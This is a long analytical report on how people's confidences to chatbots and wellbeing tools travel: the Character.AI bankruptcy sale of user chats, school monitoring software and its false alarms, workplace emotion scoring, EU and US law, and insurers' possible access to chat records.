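Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a customer service software company that it had founded and partly owned. The charity argued that it had removed identifying details, that its terms disclosed the arrangement, and that the income would support the helpline. After Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

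Removing names addresses only part of the objection. The texters wrote because they were in crisis, and few could have expected their words to help a company handle customer complaints. This is a clear example of secondary use, even though nobody sold a list of names. Accepting long terms of service during a crisis is also very weak evidence of consent.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users create and talk to characters, including some that pose as therapists. In October 2026 it had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and facing lawsuits and investigations over the safety of its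 products, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

Disney made the opening bid for some of the assets, offering $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. The bid did not include the app or any user data. The company still had to find a buyer for the app, brand, AI models and accounts, or the service might have had to close.

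#### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

American bankruptcy law has special rules on selling personal data because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC and most state attorneys general sued when Toysmart tried to sell a database of 250,000 customers whose information it had promised never to share. The FTC settled, allowing a sale on certain conditions.

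Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, prohibits transfers of that data to unaffiliated parties. The company can then sell the data only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or after a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court approves the sale following notice and a hearing. The ombudsman is an independent adviser who tells the court what consumers would lose or gain and how to reduce the harm.

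This restriction, the strictest part of the law, applies only if the policy prohibits transfers. Most companies therefore include a transfer clause, which tells users that their data may pass to a new owner if the company sells its business or assets. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) quotes an August 2025 version of Character.AI's policy, under which the company "may disclose certain information" in such a deal.

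These clauses have a commercial purpose. When Texas objected to the sale of a bankrupt dating site's data, one response was that nobody would buy a site with 43 million members without access to them. Even when a clause permits a transfer, other laws can still limit what the new owner does with the data, including the federal rules on data from children under 13.

The Bankruptcy Code also has a dated definition of personal data. It lists items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, along with other information that would identify a person or help someone contact them. Two years of messages about loneliness are far more sensitive than an email address, but they fit this definition less clearly.

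#### The dispute over an ombudsman

On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. One requires the buyer to honour users' opt-outs, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, objected to the company's sale procedures on 27 October and asked for an ombudsman. Smalley reports that it called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July while "actively seeking to sell its assets". It wanted to know what the company had told users about a sale in earlier versions, especially since the chatbot had assured people that their conversations were confidential. The timing matters because the policy in effect on the filing date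 is the one that counts legally, which gives a failing company a reason to rewrite its policy before filing. It is not clear whether Character.AI changed its transfer clause in July.

Two days later the states adopted the objection in full. They added that the company had not made clear that it might be selling the whole platform (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*). The company replied that its policy already permitted the transfer, so the law didn't require an ombudsman, and that it was too short of cash for a much longer process.

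At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated he would overrule the objections to the sale procedures and only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. The court later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Notice of her appointment came on 18 November, less than three weeks before the final sale hearing. She can advise the judge but can't block the sale.

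#### The buyer and its contract

On 5 November the company published a standard contract for bidders. It contained none of the states' nine conditions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Nine days later the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to reveal the name, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

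*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November. The contract requires a court order that transfers chats and account data without "any further consent of any third parties". The order must also find that the buyer isn't liable for users' past interactions with the chatbots. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent, age checks and children expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety for the period after that.

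Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai has more than 21 million US accounts, so the cash comes to about $1.18 per account. That sum covers more than the data, because the buyer also gets the app, the brand, the models and users in other countries. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the buyer also gets the company's accounts with advertising networks.

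#### The case for continuing the service

Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the new owner is committed to its safety and privacy standards, and that the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer.

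This is a serious argument. Chiu and Foote found in interviews that some companion users fear losing their conversations more than they fear a company holding too much data. If the platform closed, those users would lose the characters they talk to every day. An owner that intends to run the service also has a reason to protect its reputation, unlike a broker that buys a database once. Excluding under-18s is also a real concession, since the states had complained in November that the sale would include more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors.

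The argument for transferring accounts is weaker for people who have stopped using the service, because they gain little from continuity. If Character.AI has 12 million monthly users worldwide and 21 million accounts in the United States, at least about 9 million of those American accounts probably go unused in a given month. The company could transfer the active accounts and delete the others unless their owners asked to keep them.

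#### The states' answer

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and that it could resell the data. They also pointed out that the records include risk scores Character.AI assigned to users it flagged. These scores, created to protect users, may be some of the most sensitive data in the sale. If Character.AI's classifiers produce many false alarms, as searches for rare dangers usually do, the buyer will also receive damaging scores about people who were never at risk.

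The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to changes. She said this before the company published the signed contract, which includes a request that the court not impose any obligation the buyer hasn't accepted. She also argued that users should at least have to opt in before their data is transferred.

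The states' argument doesn't depend on Smirks and Pangs having bad intentions. The firm may sincerely plan to run the app, but it could run short of money, as Character.AI did, and then find that the chats are its most valuable asset. Users would struggle to enforce a commitment made in a press release. If the buyer intends to keep the existing standards, accepting them as terms of the court's order should be a fairly small burden.

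The exclusion of under-18s misses a 15-year-old who claimed to be 21, unless the company's age checks caught her. Deleting children's chats also doesn't remove whatever the AI models learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that the company trains its models on users' interactions, and wants the sale paused until the court knows how the company built them. He cites two cases where the FTC ordered companies to destroy models or algorithms built from improperly obtained data: WW International's weight-loss app for children, Kurbo, and the photo app Everalbum.

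Destroying the models could leave little to sell and might close the service to adults who did nothing wrong. Checking the models first is a more modest request and seems feasible, because Character.AI told the buyer it has records of where each model's transferred training data came from.

The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2025 suggests that buyers will accept conditions on how they handle customer data. The nonprofit buyer, TTAM, agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Several states reached arrangements with TTAM, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected, according to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, which approved the sale over their objections.

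Neither of the Character.AI sales is final. Judge Shannon is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete both around 31 December. If he imposes conditions that Smirks and Pangs refuses, it may be able to withdraw. The platform could then go to the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which offered $22.5 million in cash, and the court would face the same questions about what that owner may do with the chats.

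## Schools and employers

Schools and employers can often see what people tell a chatbot because they supply the account or the device. In the United States, thousands of school districts use software that scans students' writing, sometimes including chatbot conversations, and alerts staff to signs of danger. The software finds some students who need help, but many of its alerts are false, and there is no good evidence that it prevents suicides. Employers' tools include voice software that scores each worker's calls and wellbeing chatbots that report only group figures. In a small group, those figures can still reveal one person's state of mind.

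Consent counts for little in schools and workplaces. A consumer who dislikes a chatbot's terms can stop using it, but a student can't easily refuse a school laptop, and a worker who refuses the company's software may lose her job. A school can also act on what it learns by calling a parent or the police or suspending the student, and an employer can withhold a promotion.

In a 2025 survey, 31% of the American high school students who talked to AI for personal reasons had done so on a device or software from their school, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. Students who own a laptop can keep such conversations away from the school, so school monitoring falls most heavily on those who can't afford one.

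### How schools monitor students' writing

Gaggle, one of the largest monitoring companies, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how its software works. The software scans what students write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and what they do in their school accounts on other devices. When it detects possible self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. The reviewers alert the school if they think the problem may be serious, and telephone an official if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

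In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) searched procurement records and a directory of educational technology. They found 14 companies offering similar services and categorized what each one advertised on its website.

| What the company advertises | Companies out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring around the clock, in and out of school | 12 |
| AI that flags students' activity | 10 |
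| A human team that reviews alerts | 6 |
| Monitoring of some activity on personal accounts | 6 |
| Monitoring of some activity on students' own phones and computers | 5 |
| A "risk" or "wellness" score for each student | 4 |
| Contacting the police after hours when the company thinks it necessary | 2 |

These figures describe the companies' marketing in the first half of 2024, not tested behaviour. O'Daffer and colleagues counted Gaggle among the companies without human review, but Bryan and Lurye describe it as having human reviewers, so more than six companies may have them.

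The scores deserve more attention than they get because they describe the student, while an alert is about one message. A teacher who sees a student's score may treat her differently long after the joke or essay that raised it. Some schools also make predictions from other data. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, a report on the same 2025 survey, 20% of teachers said their school or district analysed student data to predict who was likely to commit a crime or an act of violence.

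Monitoring companies have extended their products to chatbots. GoGuardian (2025) announced that its Beacon software could detect signs of self-harm in students' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Talkie, and alert the school. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) quotes one company's warning to schools that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly". The warning has some basis, but the company has a commercial interest in making it.

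Some schools give students a chatbot that also monitors them. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, the wellbeing chatbot Alongside screens everything students type for mentions of self-harm, suicide, homicide, abuse or harassment. When it detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If she confirms a severe problem, it directs her to a helpline, helps her write a safety plan, and sends school staff an email and a text message. If she says it misunderstood, one of the company's clinical staff reads the chat within 24 hours.

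Asking the student first is an easy way to catch misunderstandings, but none of OpenAI's alerts appear to include this step. A frightened student may deny that anything is wrong, but the clinical review provides a second check.

### What the software finds in chatbot conversations

The largest published set of results comes from *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) by Securly, which sells web filtering and monitoring. The company analysed conversations from 1,312 school districts between December 2025 and February 2026. Its software flagged 24,174 prompts for possible self-harm, violence or bullying. That is about one flag for every five students who used AI, though some students probably accounted for many of the flags.

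| Chatbot | Conversations | Flagged prompts | Flags per 1,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 508,218 | 19,580 | 39 |
| Gemini | 250,645 | 4,093 | 16 |
| Securly's own chatbot | 334,244 | 438 | 1.3 |

Students may use the school's chatbot for assigned work and take their troubles to ChatGPT, or they may suspect that the school's chatbot is monitoring them. In either case, a school that scanned only its official chatbot would miss most of what the software is meant to detect.

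Securly doesn't report how many of its flags were correct. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, notes that the company flagged about 2% of AI interactions but 0.4% of internet searches. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein that it was too early to explain the gap. She said the company had spent years refining its system for searches, while its work on AI conversations was new. Students may well disclose more to a chatbot than to a search engine, but a less refined system would also raise more false alarms.

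Klein describes a student who asked a language model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly revealed the student's identity to the school district. An alert like this could get a child help that evening. But a school official could also phone the mother before the email arrives, and the student would lose the chance to tell her as they had planned.

### How often the alerts are wrong

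Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from schools that kept their own. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

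Being right a third of the time is good for a search for rare dangers. The illustrative suicide classifier described earlier was right about 12% of the time, even with 99% specificity. Gaggle may do better because its reviewers probably remove many mistakes and its software also looks for bullying, which is much more common than suicidal planning.

In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, triggered at least one alert between October 2023 and October 2024. About one in five American high school students told a federal survey in 2023 that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so the alert rate isn't unreasonable in itself, but the software may be flagging different students. At the district's arts school, about one student in four triggered an alert, including one who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

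False alarms do the least harm when they lead to a friendly conversation. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that alerts let her meet students she didn't know, and a meeting like that can be useful even if the alert was a mistake.

### When the police become involved

In August 2023, Gaggle's software flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made after friends teased her about her tan. Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, and her parents sued the school system.

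Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law gives officials less room to act on their judgement that a message was only a joke, which makes the software's mistakes much more serious.

Police can also become involved when a student is a danger only to herself. The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health emergencies. Some of those children may have been in immediate danger, but an advocate told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

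In a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 44% of teachers reported that monitoring had led the police to contact students. Among teachers whose schools monitored outside school hours, 37% said that after-hours alerts went directly to the police. These figures reflect teachers' impressions, not a count of cases. Sending alerts directly to the police bypasses the counsellors and teachers who know the student and are most likely to recognise a joke.

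### Whether monitoring prevents suicide

Schools have good reasons to want early warning. Suicide is a leading cause of death among teenagers, families often don't know that a child is struggling, and a school that ignored a warning could face a lawsuit. K-12 Dive reports that school staff have described successes to RAND's researchers. In one district near Seattle, a student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages that she knew Gaggle would pass to staff.

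Individual successes don't show whether monitoring reduces suicides overall. In 2023, RAND found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and in January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that there was too little data to tell how well the software identifies students at risk.

The strongest evidence for GoGuardian Beacon is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties where schools consistently used Beacon with 1,236 where they didn't. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustments for demographics and region.

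The size of the effect is a reason for doubt, because not every young person in a county attends a school with Beacon. If half of them did, the software would have had to cut suicides among those students by about 53% to produce the county figure. Districts that buy monitoring software may also have hired counsellors or recovered from the pandemic differently. The analysis doesn't appear to be independent either, since GoGuardian (2025) writes "We analyzed" in a blog post about it. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, in which some willing districts would get the software a year later than others.

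Companies' claims about lives saved are much weaker. GoGuardian states that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm", but its footnote shows that this is the number of students whom alerts identified as at risk. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, a figure that EFF, an American digital rights group, attributes to the company's own "shaky metrics".

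Monitoring also does harm that these counts don't include. When reporters requested records from the Vancouver district, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, accounts of depression and role-play with chatbots. At least six of the students had written about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. A girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

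Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, which Bryan and Lurye compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. A school whose staff can't see a distressed student within a day should probably spend any extra money on hiring more staff.

### What American student-privacy law permits

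The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) restricts how schools disclose students' records but still permits much monitoring. A school can give a contractor identifiable student data without parental consent if the contractor does work that school staff would otherwise do, handles the data under the school's direct control, and uses it only for that work. In an emergency, the school can also disclose records to the police or anyone else who needs them to protect someone's health or safety.

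FERPA covers records that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains about a student. A saved alert probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether text that software scans and discards does. Education Week (2021) called the act's application to data from monitoring software uncertain. According to an essay in Time on the RAND findings, no national rule restricts much of what companies collect, store or share.

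Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), parents can inspect their child's education records until the child turns 18 or enters college. This lets a parent challenge a false alert, but a hostile parent could also read what the child wrote about her sexuality. Families can't sue under FERPA itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the act gives individuals no right to sue.

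Students have therefore challenged school monitoring under the Constitution. In August 2025, nine current and former students in Lawrence sued their district, alleging that its searches of student journalists' files violated their rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that school officials generally need reasonable grounds to search a student, but monitoring software scans all students without individual suspicion. However, the Court has allowed schools to drug-test athletes without such suspicion, so the district also has precedents in its favor.

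The district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and argues that it needs such software to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act. The act requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to filter the internet and have a policy of monitoring minors' online activity. But it explicitly does not require them to track any identifiable user, so it gives little support for scanning each student's documents.

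In April 2026, the judge dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because they were no longer subject to it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. High school lasts four years and constitutional cases can last longer, so few students will still be enrolled when a court decides such a claim.

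The judge also found that the district had broken state law by failing to respond properly to the students' requests for records about the software. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reports that the district had wanted to charge almost $13,000 to process the requests, and that it had to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal fees and costs. The main case was still pending in late July 2026.

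### Emotion scoring and message analysis at work

Call centres were among the first workplaces to score workers' voices. In 2019 Kevin Roose described in The New York Times how the insurer MetLife used software from Cogito that showed agents a speedometer if they talked too fast, a coffee cup if they sounded tired, and a heart if they seemed to lack empathy. Supervisors could see how many prompts each agent had received, and the software alerted them if an agent minimised the window. MetLife credited the software with a 13% rise in customer satisfaction, but this is weak evidence because it is the company's own before-and-after figure.

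Meeting software can apply similar methods to colleagues and clients. In 2022 Zoom introduced a product that analysed the sentiment of recorded sales calls. More than two dozen rights groups asked the company to abandon emotion analysis, arguing that it was unreliable and discriminatory.

Other tools analyse what employees type. CNBC reported in 2024 that large companies, including Walmart and Delta, used software from the firm Aware to analyse messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said its analytics product showed how groups of employees felt and couldn't name individuals. The firm had a separate tool for investigations that could name them.

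Some employers pay for a wellbeing chatbot that staff can use when they are stressed, low or unable to sleep. Providers normally promise that the employer will never see conversations, only totals such as the number of users and the most common topics. The product depends on this promise, because few people would tell a chatbot about their panic attacks if their manager could read the conversation.

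| Tool | What the employer typically sees |
| --- | --- |
| Voice scoring in a call centre | Individual scores, sometimes during the call |
| Sentiment analysis of meetings | Scores for each meeting, and sometimes each speaker |
| Analysis of staff messages | Group averages, with names available in an investigation |
| Wellbeing chatbot | Group totals, but no conversations |
| General assistant on a work account | Potentially the full conversation |

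A worker can easily confuse the services in the last two rows. At 2:10 in the morning, Ruth may not think about whether she has the wellbeing chatbot or the company's ChatGPT account open. If she wrote about her father to the chatbot, her employer should see only that one more person had used it, but an administrator might be able to read the same words in the ChatGPT account.

### How averages reveal individuals

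Suppose Ruth's employer receives a monthly average mood for her team of six, on a scale from 1 to 9. In May the average is 5.0. In June Ruth is on leave and the average for the other five is 5.6. If her colleagues felt the same in both months, her manager can work out her score for May:

6 × 5.0 − 5 × 5.6 = 2.0

The result isn't exact, because her colleagues' moods will have changed a little. Ruth's score was 3 if their true average in May was 5.4, or 1 if it was 5.8. The manager would still learn that she was probably very unhappy, although the employer had never received an individual score.

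Many reporting tools hide results for groups below a minimum size, often five or ten people. This prevents reports on very small groups from revealing individual scores, but a reader can still work out a score by comparing reports on overlapping groups. If one report covers a team of twelve and another covers the eleven who work full time, both meet a minimum of ten. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the part-time worker's exact score.

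Group results can also expose individuals even if the reader does no calculations. A report that everyone in a team shows signs of burnout describes each member. If a manager reads that one person in a team of ten asked about suicide, the manager will try to guess who it was, and the wrong person may suffer.

A provider can add a small random error to each figure so that nobody can isolate one person's data. This works well only for large groups. On a nine-point scale, one person can move the average of 1,000 people by at most 0.008 points, so a tiny error hides that person's effect. In a group of ten, one person can move the average by 0.8 points, and an error large enough to hide that would also hide most real changes in the team's mood. For small teams, it is therefore sensible to report nothing. Employers that object to this rule may be more interested in individuals than they admit,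 since they could still learn whether a department of 400 is overworked.

### Effects on workers

Most research on workplace monitoring concerns activity and performance, not emotions. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined the results of 70 samples of workers. Electronic monitoring had essentially no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01), but it was associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). Both associations are small, but they should concern an employer that monitors people to improve their wellbeing.

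Emotion scoring may itself be a burden on workers. In a 2023 study, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers. Participants saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy, and some expected to hide their feelings by performing the emotions it rewarded. Call centre agents already have to sound cheerful to customers. When software scores their cheerfulness, they have to perform for it too, which leaves them less time when they can stop acting.

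The sample was small, and many interviewees described what they expected rather than what they had experienced. In a larger survey by Andalibi's group, about a third of 395 American adults expected no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work. The others saw at least some possible benefit, such as an employer noticing that people were overworked.

### Three tools under the EU's emotion ban

The European Commission interprets the EU's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools as covering only inferences from biometric data. Of two tools that serve much the same purpose, one may therefore fall under the ban while the other does not.

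The ban does not cover a wellbeing chatbot that infers stress from typed messages, but the GDPR does. If the chatbot gained a voice mode that inferred stress from an employee's tone, the ban would normally apply, and the chatbot would be unlikely to qualify for the narrow medical exception.

Software that scores the emotions in call centre agents' voices is banned, but each feature has to be assessed separately. Cogito's speedometer icon would probably be legal because it responds to how fast the agent speaks, which is observable. The coffee cup icon, which signals fatigue, might be legal because the Commission doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The heart icon probably wouldn't be legal because it appears to judge the agent's attitude, which the Commission treats as equivalent to emotion.

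A call centre may still score its customers' emotions, but the recording includes both voices, and the Commission requires employers to ensure that such a system doesn't track staff. The safest design would analyse only the customer's side of the call. The GDPR can lead to a similar result. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that when the Hungarian authority ruled against Budapest Bank's voice analysis, it required employees' interests to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

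A tutoring bot is allowed to infer frustration from repeated wrong answers or from a student typing "I hate this". But if the school requires her to use the bot, it is not allowed to infer frustration from her face, voice or typing rhythm, even if the only result is an easier question.

This rule has a drawback, since some evidence suggests that such tutors can help. In an experiment published in 2010, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues tested a tutor that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and dialogue, and responded to them. In the second session, it helped students who knew little about the subject, but not those who knew more. The benefit seems too limited to justify monitoring every child with a camera, especially when wrong answers provide so much information.

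### What American employment and disability law adds

No federal law in the United States bans emotion recognition at work. Federal wiretapping law generally lets employers read messages on their own systems. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring, but a worker who objects has little choice except to turn down the job.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) offers more protection. Under the Act, an employer may require a medical examination of a current employee, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test used in deciding promotions was a medical examination, partly because it could reveal mental illness. Software sold to detect depression in staff would probably count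 too, but software that scores "energy" or "empathy" probably wouldn't, even if a depressed worker reliably scored badly. It is also unclear whether running a model over messages an employee has already sent counts as examining her.

If an employer offers a wellbeing chatbot as part of a voluntary health programme, federal regulations allow the employer to receive medical information only in aggregate form that isn't reasonably likely to disclose any employee's identity. The monthly average for Ruth's team of six would probably fail that test. HIPAA may also apply if the chatbot is part of the employer's health plan, but not if the employer offers it directly.

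The ADA also covers people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a disability. If Ruth's manager demoted her because software had labelled her depressed, she might have a claim even if the label was false, unless the supposed condition was both minor and brief. An autistic agent whose flat voice led to low empathy scores could ask for a different method of assessment as a reasonable accommodation. Both cases would be hard to prove, because a worker who never sees her score may not know that it affected the decision.

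The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using voice stress analysers to judge honesty, but not mood. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who discuss pay and conditions with each other. Software that reports rising anger in a warehouse could alert managers to a union campaign before anyone announces it, and the Act generally bars employers from spying on union activity.

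### Whether a duty of care justifies monitoring

Employers who monitor mood often appeal to their duty to protect workers' health. In the EU this duty covers every aspect of work, but monitoring is not the only way to meet it. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume that a worker can cope with the normal pressures of the job unless it knows of a particular problem. It added that an employer offering confidential advice with access to treatment was unlikely to be in breach of its duty. An employer that collects mood scores, by contrast, may learn of problems that it then has to act on.

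Confidential support may not improve workers' wellbeing. In 2024 William Fleming used data on more than 46,000 British workers to compare those who had used individual wellbeing programmes, including apps, with colleagues who hadn't. The users were generally no better off. Unhappy people may be more likely to use such programmes, which would hide a benefit, but employers can't assume that buying a chatbot has dealt with their workers' unhappiness. If the cause is overwork, employers need to reduce workloads.

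The case for monitoring is stronger in jobs where one person's mental health crisis can kill others. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed his illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board. A system that had detected his condition might have saved them. But French investigators concluded that pilots' fear of losing their licences and income discouraged them from disclosing mental illness. They recommended peer support and better protection against that loss. A pilot who knew his employer's chatbot was assessing his mood would have the same reason to hide his illness from it.

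## Insurers, courts and government demands

No insurer is publicly known to have used mood data from a chatbot to set a price or decide a claim. Courts and police do use chatbot conversations as evidence, and government requests for them are growing quickly. An insurer would most plausibly see someone's chats in a lawsuit, because people who seek compensation for depression or distress usually have to let the other side examine their mental health.

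### What is known about insurers

Most published material on chatbots and insurance is about problems other than insurers looking at chat histories. Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* concerns liability cover for companies accused of harming people with their chatbots. *Customers releasing sensitive data making AI-generated enquiries* (Simons, 2025) reports that British customers disclose sensitive data when they use services such as ChatGPT to write enquiries about protection insurance, which covers death, illness and loss of income. Those customers send the information themselves, so the report isn't evidence that insurers look at chat histories.

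The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it never happens. Insurers rarely publish their pricing models, and a rejected applicant may not learn which record counted against her. But insurers have little need for chatbot data, since they can often get medical records and prescription histories. PAIR's mood estimate, which is wrong one time in five, would add little to a list of Ruth's prescriptions.

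### How chat records could reach an insurer

An American who applies for life insurance normally signs an authorisation that lets the insurer obtain her medical information. These authorisations typically name doctors, pharmacies and other insurers, but some also cover any organisation with information about the applicant's health. An insurer could try to use such a clause to get her chats from a chatbot company, or it could ask the applicant to export and send them herself. If she refused, the insurer might reject her application.

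The insurer could also ask for Ruth's chats after her death. In the first two years of a policy, American life insurers can generally investigate whether the applicant gave false answers, and cancel the policy if the truth would have changed their decision. If Ruth had denied ever having depression, her chats about the previous year's depression could cost her family the payout.

Insurers might also get data on people's moods from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. In a 2023 study for Duke University, Joanne Kim contacted 37 brokers and found 11 willing to sell data on Americans' mental health, including depression and insomnia. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension, had copied its millions of users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and shared them with an affiliated broker. Neither report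 showed that an insurer had bought the data.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts the sale of personal data to insurers. A broker that supplies reports for deciding whom to insure needs the person's consent to include medical information, and an insurer that refuses an applicant or charges her more because of a report must tell her. These rules don't always keep people informed. In 2024 The New York Times reported that General Motors had passed data on customers' driving to brokers, and that insurers had used it to set prices, without many of the drivers knowing. Mood data could reach insurers the same way, although health data has more legal protection than driving data.

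Insurers can also collect data through wellness programmes. In 2018 the American life insurer John Hancock added a programme rewarding healthy behaviour to all its policies. Customers can record their behaviour with a fitness tracker. An insurer could offer a wellbeing chatbot in the same way. A discount for opening the app once a week would reveal little, but a discount for improved mood would require the insurer, or a firm working for it, to measure mood. The legal scholar Scott Peppet has pointed out that such schemes also pressure people who decline. If everyone with a good score shares it, the insurer can assume that anyone who refuses has a bad one.

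The last route, a disputed claim, has the closest precedents. In 2009 Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on long-term leave for depression, said the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits after seeing Facebook photographs of her having fun at a party and on holiday. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of such material. A cheerful chat log could mislead an insurer just as easily, because someone with depression can still plan a holiday or joke with a chatbot.

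Lawyers who defend injury claims are already looking for claimants' chatbot conversations. Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, a guide from an American defence firm, recommends asking injured people whether they have discussed the incident, their injuries or their damages with a chatbot, then making narrow requests for those conversations. The guide isn't evidence of any insurer's practice, but liability insurers usually pay for the defence in such cases, so what the lawyers find can affect how much the insurer offers to settle.

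Someone who claims damages for distress will struggle to keep records of their moods out of the case. In *Daniel Szalkiewicz & Associates, P.C. v. Liu* (2025), which did not involve AI, a woman claimed to have suffered severe anxiety and fear. The New York Supreme Court held that she had put her mental condition in issue, so her opponents were entitled to evidence about it.

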